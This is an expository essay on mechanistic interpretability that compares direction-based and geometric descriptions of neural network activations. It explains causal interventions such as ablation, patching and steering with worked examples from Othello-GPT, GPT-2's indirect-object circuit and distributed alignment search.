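# Causal Interventions and the Preference for Directions over Geometric Descriptions in Interpretability

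## What is compared, and what an intervention on a network is

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the quantities it computes along the way. Many of its results are claims about what a network represents, for example that a language model tracks the sentiment of a film review or the day of the week. Researchers have put such claims in several geometric forms, and one of them, the direction, has become the standard. One explanation is that a direction gives researchers a procedure for changing the network, so they can test a claim about the direction by experiment and then put it to use. Whether this explains the preference depends partly on whether the other forms inherently lacked such procedures, had procedures that researchers ignored, or gained them only later.

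All of these claims concern activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model with 24 layers, each activation has 2,048 numbers. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each activation is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the activations from a large collection of texts form a cloud of points.

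### Four ways to describe the cloud

A direction is a fixed vector d in activation space that stands for one concept wherever the activation lies. The product d·x measures how far an activation x reaches along d, and so how strongly the concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) links the idea's prominence to word vectors from 2013, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Its strong form covers all features a network uses, and its weak form covers only some. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong form, including circles that represent weekdays and spirals that represent numbers. The weak form is hard to refute,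 because other concepts may still be directions even if one is not. Use of the term has still grown, from two new papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025 by the survey's count. Papers in the largest group the survey lists assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools.

A region is a part of the space that a researcher treats as one unit. A concept is identified mainly by where an activation lies, and distance along an axis is secondary. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted up to 32,000 Gaussian clusters to the activations of two language models. Each cluster has a centroid and its own ten axes along which its members vary. The fit gives the probability that an activation belongs to each cluster. Some clusters were narrow, such as one for the word "in" in varying contexts, and others were broad, covering films or emotions. A polytope, another kind of region,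 is a set of inputs on which a network with piecewise-linear units computes a single affine function.

A manifold is a curve or curved surface on which the activations for a concept lie. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked a language model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations from questions with the same correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve formed a closed loop, with the days in calendar order.

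Topological descriptions keep less than this, recording only properties that bending and stretching don't change. These are chiefly the Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. The weekday curve has one piece and one loop, whether it is round or squashed and wherever it sits in the space. Measured activations are scattered points, so researchers usually use persistent homology, which records the distance scales at which pieces, loops and voids appear and vanish. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) cites earlier work in which the Betti numbers of the data fell from layer to layer, as if the network were simplifying the data's shape before classifying it.

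The four overlap, so the dispute is over which unit to start from. A circle of weekdays lies in a plane spanned by two directions, and a Gaussian cluster has directions inside it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, so a circle that no single direction captures is still compatible with a two-dimensional linear account.

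### What a probe leaves open

Each kind of description begins as an observation, which can be true of a network but irrelevant to what the network does. The best-studied example is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021) says in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely took this use for granted.

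A toy network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the gap between what a probe can recover and what affects the output. The network takes three integers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe can recover i + j from the first unit without error, but setting that unit to any other value does not change the output.

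Something similar happens in real models. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a language model that fills in words from context. A linear probe could tell whether a word opened a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues then removed from the activations the directions that made this property linearly predictable, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it to 62%. Over the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage that removal caused. As a possible explanation for the phrase result, they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely carry the information along afterwards. Even so, someone relying on the probe alone would have wrongly concluded that BERT was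 using the information at the layer being probed.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states this as a rule: probes generate hypotheses about causes, and confirming them takes further work such as causal interventions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain which claims each kind of evidence supports, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. A good probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable at a layer. An edit that changes how often the model refuses supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not the claim that what was edited is *the* refusal mechanism.

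### Three edits, worked on one activation

An intervention changes an activation or a weight inside the network and observes what happens to the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express its effect as a difference. Let m be some measure of the output, such as the probability of a word, and let z be the internal quantity under study, with the value z₁ in a normal run. The indirect effect of z is then

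m(input, z = z₁) − m(input, do(z = z₂)),

where "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes.

Researchers commonly use three edits with a direction d of length 1. Let x be the activation to edit, a the activation at the same place when the network runs on another input, and α a chosen strength. The results below are for a two-number activation, x = (3, 4), with d = (1, 0), a = (−2, 1) and α = 2.

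| Edit | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation along d | x′ = x − (d·x)d | (0, 4) |
| Patching along d | x′ = x + (d·a − d·x)d | (−2, 4) |
| Steering along d | x′ = x + αd | (5, 4) |
| Patching the whole activation | x′ = a | (−2, 1) |

Since d·x = 3, ablation subtracts (3, 0). Patching along d adds −5 times d, because the component along d is 3 in x and −2 in the other run. Steering adds 2 times d regardless of x. All three leave the 4 unchanged. Patching the whole activation, in the last row, replaces both numbers and doesn't use d.

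The ablation formula sets the coordinate along d to zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes is an arbitrary value, not a neutral one. A common alternative sets the coordinate to its average. If the average activation were (1, 2), this would give (1, 4) instead of (0, 4).

Yao and colleagues note that steering also depends on the vector's length, while ablation depends only on the line it lies along. If we replace d with (2, 0), steering with strength 2 gives (7, 4), but ablation still gives (0, 4) because it first rescales the vector to length 1. They also show that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If we stretch the first axis by a factor of two, the first entry of a steering vector doubles while the first entry of the matching probe halves. So an accurate probe's weights don't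 necessarily make a good steering vector. Many researchers instead use a mean-difference vector, which is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it.

Ablation tests whether something in a network is necessary for a behaviour by removing it, and steering tests whether it is sufficient by inserting it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that ablation suggests necessity only on the inputs tested, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a given context. Patching can test either, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests sufficiency, and copying the other way tests necessity.

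Neither result implies the other. Suppose a component C fires only when A and B both do. Breaking A stops C from firing, but in a run where both are broken, repairing A alone does not restore C. If C instead fires when either A or B does, breaking A has no effect on C because B still fires, but in a run where both are broken, repairing A is enough to restore C. Heimersheim and Nanda report that language models contain arrangements of this second kind, with backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a representation is unused.

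### The random-direction control

Any large enough change to a network's activations will change its output. If steering along d changes the output, the cause may therefore not be the concept that d stands for. Steering may have moved the activation to a region that the later layers handle badly. The natural check is to steer equally far in a random direction.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, used this check to test whether a direction controls the language in which a model writes. Using 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, Srivastav computed the principal components of each layer's activations, the axes along which they vary most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. A steering strength of 1 equals the average distance between the languages along that axis. Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B answered English prompts with no Chinese. Steering at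 layer 18 with strength 5 made 99.4% of the characters it produced Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length. Steering the opposite way at the same layer reduced the Chinese share of output on Chinese prompts from 89% to 0.1%, while random directions reduced it only to 86.6%.

A push of five times the normal distance between two languages is so large that its size alone might explain the switch. The random rows make that explanation unlikely. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular (the typical cosine between them is about 0.02), so the control moves the activation just as far but hardly moves it along the language axis.

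In the same study, the axis was sufficient to change the output language at Qwen's middle layers but not necessary there for producing Chinese. Steering Chinese prompts towards English worked smoothly across these layers, yet ablating the axis at early and middle layers left the output at its usual 89% Chinese. Ablation reduced that share only at the last layer, where it fell to 17.6% and English took its place. Srivastav infers that the model stores language partly redundantly, over more than one dimension. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, random pushes in the late layers also caused some drift between languages, so the effect there is less specific. In the final layer of both models, steering tends to produce repetitive loops, which would be scored as successes if the measure were a count of Chinese characters.

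The strictness of a random control depends on what it holds fixed. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds. The first draws directions uniformly from the whole space and preserves only the size of the change to the activations. The second draws directions from the eight leading principal components, so they stay where activations vary. The third rebuilds the steering vector from the same example pairs after flipping the sign of each pair at random, which is meant to remove the link to the concept and keep everything else. Srivastav's control is of the first and least strict kind. Because the language axis is itself a principal component, comparing it with other leading components would have been more informative.

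Removal needs the control as much as insertion does. Elazar and colleagues included one, but a later study using the same kind of control undermined part of their result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for labels of grammatical dependency. The original method removed 779 directions, and BERT's accuracy dropped from 94% to 8.7%. Removing 779 random directions lowered accuracy even further, to 4.7%, so the first drop does not show that BERT uses the dependency information. A more precise method, based on differences between class averages, removed only 41 directions. Accuracy then fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions, supporting the causal claim after all.

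Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an illusion that random controls do not catch. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output depends only on the second. The activation is (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B, so the inputs differ only in the coordinate that does not affect the output. Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 1). This changes the second coordinate and therefore the output, so the diagonal appears to be where the network represents the difference between A and B. But patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. The diagonal patch changes the output through a pathway that the network was not using to distinguish the inputs.

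### The claim, stated so that it can fail

When the method works, a single direction can be used to test necessity, test sufficiency and crudely control a model's output. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) applied all three edits to sentiment directions. In one model, patching along a mean-difference vector changed the gap between the scores for positive and negative words by 74%, compared with 0.4% for a random direction. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Adding negative multiples of the direction made the continuation of a glowing review steadily more hostile.

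The claim under test is that directions became the standard unit because a direction specifies an edit at every point of the space. Given d and a strength, the formula returns a new activation for any x. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) refers to a "direct handle" on the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists the link from explanation to intervention as one of the field's major strengths, but calls steering fragile. The other descriptions need something more before they specify an edit.

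A region provides a test of whether an activation x lies inside it, but doesn't determine where to move x if it lies outside, so the researcher has to choose a target. Shafran and colleagues choose the centroid μ and move x part of the way there, x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ. With μ = (−1, 2) and α = ½, the activation (3, 4) moves to (1, 3), while (−5, 2) moves to (−3, 2). The first moves left and the second moves right, which no single steering vector could do. The nearest point on the region's edge, or a typical member, would also have passed the membership test as a target.

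Moving along a manifold requires coordinates on it. On a circle of radius 1, the angle u can serve as the coordinate, with each angle giving the point (cos u, sin u). The straight path from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) passes through the centre, (0, 0), where none of the activations lie. Moving the angle from 0 to 180 degrees instead follows the curve through (0, 1). Researchers must first fit the curve and its coordinates to data, and decide which way round to go. Wurgaft and colleagues needed a reduction to 64 dimensions, a set of averages and a fitted spline before they could move along the curve.

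Topological properties are harder still to intervene on, because a Betti number describes a set of points. A single activation has one connected component and no loops wherever it lies, so moving it cannot change its topology. Adding the same steering vector to every activation shifts the whole cloud without changing its Betti numbers. Knowing that a loop exists also does not identify the activations that form it. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) stresses that many different cycles in the data can represent the same recorded loop, and *HOLE* (2025) stresses that topological summaries omit, by design, the link between a feature and the labelled points that compose it.

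This is sound as a point about definitions, but as history it needs narrowing, because causal testing does not require directions. Patching a whole activation, for example, assumes no directions. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an experiment to find where a model handles the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence about the Louvre, copies one component's activation into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum, and checks whether the answer moves towards Paris. This locates the information without showing its geometry. Directions may have added a way to tie the edit to a description of what the activation means.

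Directions may instead have prevailed because many concepts really are close to linear. In that case, the edits work because the description is right, and their convenience explains little. To help separate the two explanations, we can check when edits for regions or curves appeared and whether researchers used them. If workable edits of this kind existed early and researchers passed them over, the mere availability of an edit cannot be the reason for the preference. If they arrived late and researchers adopted them once they had them, this supports the claim that availability shaped the preference.

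## The Othello model: the same board state edited with and without directions

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Two groups of researchers edited its internal representation of the board state. The first group did this without knowing any direction for the board state, and the second did it by adding a vector. Comparing the two edits shows fairly directly what a direction contributes to a causal test.

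Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can affect squares far from where the disc lands. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares played, such as "E3". In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because a version trained without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible openings, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

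### Reading the board

A network could predict legal moves by first working out the position on the board. To look for a representation of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from a single activation. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% for linear probes on an untrained network. With one hidden layer, which lets a probe compute nonlinear functions, the error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

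This left them without a direction to add or remove. But they had an accurate probe, and its gradient shows how to change an activation to change the probe's output.

### Editing by gradient descent

Suppose the moves so far have left a white disc on E6, and the researcher wants the network to continue as if that disc were black. B′ is the altered board. The version of the procedure that worked best is as follows.

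1. Run the network on the moves so far, stop after the fourth layer, and take the activation x at the latest move.
2. Give x to the nonlinear probe for that layer and compute the loss L, which is large when the probe assigns a low probability to B′.
3. Hold the probe's weights fixed and change the activation to reduce the loss: x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x, where p(x) is the probe's output and α the step size. Repeat this for several steps.
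4. Put the edited activation back and let the network compute the next layer.
5. Edit again there, continue in this way to the eighth layer, and read off the predicted moves.

The edit has to be repeated at later layers because those layers also draw on the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at the fifth layer, and it flipped back at the sixth. The change persisted after they edited later layers too. The starting layer also mattered, because very early layers don't yet represent the board reliably, and an edit confined to the last layers leaves too little computation for it to take effect.

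Li and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The unreachable boards are the harder test, since no game in the training data could have led to them. For an edited board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted every wrong inclusion and every omission as an error. Without the edit, the network averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. The edit reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06.

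### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes finding a simpler account in a weekend project. One neuron seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. This makes sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black or white.

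A linear probe for a disc's colour fails even if the network stores, along a single direction, whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Let s be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when st = 1, so the black cases for (s, t) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe can combine s and t, and Nanda guesses that the original probes had learned to do so.

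The linear colour probes beat chance, but doing so required little information about colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that a linear probe was 74.5% accurate, which is less accurate than assuming that no disc had ever been flipped. When squares were labelled relative to the player, a linear probe reached 98.6% and a nonlinear one 98.5%.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) developed the finding systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", which reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. To edit a square, they multiplied the probe's vector for the desired state by a chosen strength and added the result to the activation at each layer. They counted errors in the same way as before and added a second kind of edit, which removes a played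 disc from the board.

| Study | Edit | Change to the board | Errors with no edit | Errors after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Gradient descent | Flip a disc, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Gradient descent | Flip a disc, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Gradient descent | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Vector addition | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
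| Nanda and colleagues | Gradient descent | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Vector addition | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

### What the direction added

The two edits are about equally effective at flipping discs. Li and colleagues had already run a successful causal test in 2022, while believing that no suitable direction existed. Their formula, like vector addition, returns a new activation for any x. An accurate differentiable probe can therefore specify an edit at every point of the space, as a direction does.

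Using the direction made the edit simpler to compute, because a single vector addition replaces repeated gradient steps. It also made the change easier to describe, as the addition of a known vector for a known square. The gradient edit can move each activation differently, so the only general description of the change is that it makes the probe output the new board. If Nanda's guess about the probe is right, the gradient edit was already moving activations partly along the mine/yours direction, because the derivative of st with respect to s is t. Making a disc black then means raising s on black's turns and lowering it on white's.

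Directions also helped Nanda and colleagues trace how the network computes which squares are empty. In a transformer, an activation is the sum of what all earlier components have written, so its coordinate along a direction splits into one contribution per component. When a move occurs, attention heads in the first layer write a vector that points almost opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine of −0.86. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it, so that the network would treat such a disc as not flipped, reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

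In this case the preference for directions came before the vector edit and motivated the search for it, which complicates the idea that researchers preferred directions because they could edit with them. Nanda expected a linear representation before finding one, and worried that a truly nonlinear one would make networks much harder to reverse-engineer. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg had thought the representation really was nonlinear. Still, Nanda also held that anyone who really understood a network's internals should be able to manipulate them with simple tools, so ease of editing was already part of the standard for a good description.

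### Whether the gradient edit only fooled the probe

Gradient descent is good at finding unintended solutions. With image classifiers, it can find changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice but alter the predicted label. An edit that follows a probe's gradient might similarly change the probe's reading without changing anything the network uses, or push the activation far from any value it normally takes. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) treats such edits as attacks on the probe and recommends limiting their size. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that more powerful nonlinear edits may also damage other information, making it hard to say why behaviour changed. The problem gets worse as the permitted nonlinear maps become more flexible.

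Othello-GPT's predicted moves are a good check on both possibilities. If the edit had changed only the probe's output, the later layers would have kept predicting moves for the original board, and the error count would have stayed near 2.7. If it had damaged the activation, the predictions should have become worse. Instead, the predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board almost exactly. The probe could not have produced this result, because it was trained only on the contents of squares, and the network had to compute which moves followed. Nanda, who was suspicious of the method for the reason above, considers this very strong evidence that the representation is real and that the network uses it.

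Both benchmarks compared the edit with no edit, rather than with a random push of equal size. The lack of a random control matters less here than it would for a loosely defined behaviour, because a random push is unlikely to produce the exact set of moves that one flipped disc makes legal. The error count is a bigger weakness, since it depends only on which moves rank highest and could miss damage to the probabilities. In Nanda's early single-layer edits, the newly legal moves tended to score lower than moves that had been legal all along.

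Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained their own Othello network and compared all its output probabilities with the correct distribution for the edited board. A linear edit reduced the error by 70% and a gradient edit by 72%. Gradient descent should have done worse on this measure if it were causing more collateral damage than vector addition. The comparison is less clear in language models, where *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that every method it tested had a tradeoff between making the change complete and avoiding damage to other properties. Nonlinear methods were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers, but not in later ones.

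Edits, including linear ones, can change a probe's reading without affecting the output. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a network to predict one-dimensional views of two moving discs. They could set a disc's position so that a linear probe read the new value exactly, yet the predicted view barely changed. Checking the output is therefore necessary whichever method produced the edit.

### Where the edits stop working

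Even in standard Othello, the effect of an edit depends on the layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear edits influenced the next move only at certain layers, roughly halfway through the network. In the eight-layer network that Brodjian and colleagues trained, single-layer linear edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onward, while gradient edits had to start before the sixth. These results fit the two-step process that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) draws from earlier studies, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict moves. The second step is over by the last layer, and an edit there can only remap the output, as *MetaOthello* (2026) notes.

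The board representation also doesn't fully explain the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Edits in this half of the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using the board. The researchers suggest that it also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few empty squares remain.

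The training games also matter. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a version trained on real championship games may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board, so it does not treat the board as a single state. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the version trained on random games can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, but they left causal tests to future work. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the board layout.

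A successful vector edit also leaves open whether directions are the most basic description. The board has 192 directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that a smaller set of parts can nearly reproduce them: a vector for each square, a vector for each state and a rule for combining the two. Edits based on either these parts or the original directions brought errors close to zero, even when several squares changed at once. The researchers searched for suitable edit strengths separately for each test case, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they are. They suggest that directions may be projections of a richer structure, but do not claim that the network itself uses the factored form.

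Besides linear and gradient edits, Brodjian and colleagues tested an inverse map, a small network that takes a board and produces a complete activation to replace the original. It learns from ordinary pairs of boards and activations and needs neither a direction nor a probe's gradient. They scored edits from −1, when the predictions on the affected squares match the original board, to +1, when they match the edited one. In standard Othello the linear edit scored 0.82, the gradient edit 0.83 and the inverse map 0.81, but changing the rules of the game separates the methods much more clearly.

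They then trained a network on a variant where players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, while trapped discs still flip. A linear probe still read the board well, making 95% fewer errors than always guessing each square's most common state. But the linear edit's score fell to 0.35 and the gradient edit's to −0.06, while the inverse map scored 0.66. When they also removed flipping, all three methods failed in the main test, although the inverse map reached 0.86 after they fitted it to a single point in the game. In both variants, an edit that used no direction could control the network where the linear edit could not.

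## Activation patching in GPT-2: what it tests and how far it depends on directions

Activation patching can replace a whole activation, as the inverse map did in the Othello experiments, but it takes the replacement from another run of the same network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to work out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure would find it by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

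### Tracing the circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head reads from the current and earlier tokens and writes a vector at the current one. Wang and colleagues built pairs of prompts to find the heads that matter for this task. The first prompt in a pair repeats a name. The second uses the same template with three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", so no repetition singles out an answer.

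They measured the model's preference by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. A logit is the score a model gives a word before it turns scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher on 99.3% of them.

Their form of patching follows particular routes through the network:

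1. Run the model on both prompts and keep the output of every head.
2. Choose a head, and choose a receiver, which is either the final output or the input of some later heads.
3. Run the repeated-name prompt again, but give the receiver the chosen head's output from the three-name prompt. Other heads between the two do not see the change.
4. Compute the rest of the run as usual and record the change in the logit difference.

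A large drop means the head sends the receiver information needed for the task. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the final output and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal its position |
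| Induction heads | Signal the same position by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

To test the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it matches the full model's performance, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, differed from the full model by only 0.1. Faithfulness therefore can't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. For example, the researchers found the backup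 heads only when they disabled all the name movers and the logit difference dropped by just 5%.

A stricter test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compare how much worse each gets. Wang and colleagues found that both got worse to the same degree when they removed random sets of heads or entire groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes, which was that if the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause more of them. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%.

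These patches replace whole activations, so using them doesn't require choosing a direction. Wang and colleagues point out that their circuit, whose nodes are model components, is coarser than an earlier kind of circuit whose nodes are meaningful directions.

Even so, the patches showed something about the content of the signal as well as its location. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (the second name). Wang and colleagues made prompts that changed one of these and kept the other. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads from prompts with a different position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Prompts with a different name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. So these earlier heads mainly supply a position. The experiment separated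 position from name through its choice of prompts, without the vector for "position" that other methods would use.

The researchers used directions only in supporting checks. To confirm that the name movers copy names, they compared the heads' outputs with the vectors the model uses in its last step to score each word. Those vectors are already part of the model, so they didn't have to be searched for.

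### Patching inside an activation

Well-chosen prompts can't always isolate one quantity, because a single activation may hold several, and copying the whole activation copies them all. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed a way to copy only part of an activation.

Interchange interventions compare a proposed algorithm with the network. The experimenter picks two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the algorithm on the base, but gives one intermediate variable the value it would have on the source. The experimenter then runs the network on the base and, in the part that supposedly holds this variable, replaces the activations with those from the source. If the proposal is right, the two outputs agree.

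Their smallest example is a network that reports whether two inputs, p and q, are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The hidden units are just the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Take the base p = 0, q = 1, with hidden activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source p = 1, q = 1, with (0.60, 1.28). An algorithm that copies p from the source now has two true values and answers "true". If we assume that h₁ stores p and copy h₁, the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and it answers "false". The proposal seems to fail.

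It fails only because p does not lie along either unit. Along the direction d = (0.94, 0.34), the base has component 0 and the source has component 1. Patching along d adds d to the base activation and gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true". *Parasite Features* (2026) likewise reports that researchers usually consider it too strong to assume that concepts line up with neurons.

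In this example we can read the rotation off the weights. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it:

1. Choose a layer, a variable of the algorithm and a number of dimensions k.
2. Rotate the base and source activations with an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves lengths and angles.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotate back.
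4. Let the network finish its run and compare its output with the algorithm's.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make them agree more often, while leaving the network's weights alone.

With k = 1, this is patching along a direction, and the first row of R is d. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. The method's measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source combinations for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

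Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results. At the first layer, the method's alignment with this algorithm reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for the best alignment found by searching over groups of neurons. A rival algorithm that gives the same answers but stores only the first object as an intermediate value scored about 50%, which is chance. The intervention therefore distinguished two algorithms that can't be told apart by their outputs.

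Even a perfect score does not settle what a subspace represents. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the method found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". Further analysis split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts that identified the individual words. The model was apparently storing the words, from which the relation between them could be worked out. The equality network's subspace did not split in this way.

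Geiger and colleagues note that their definitions also allow invertible, differentiable nonlinear transformations, but that these are harder to implement efficiently. So they chose a rotation partly for practical reasons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still applies the rotation-based method, in this case to a Llama model's reasoning about cyclic concepts.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

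Gradient descent searches for any direction that produces the desired output, which may not be the direction the network uses. The two-coordinate illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe has a fuller version in a network with three hidden units that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

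Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which matches the source. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the disconnected first unit and the dormant second unit, adds 2 to each of them and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again correct, at 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third unit still holds 1. This happens because the disconnected unit differs between the two runs and the direction carries part of that difference into the dormant unit, which affects the output. Copying the first two units whole gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

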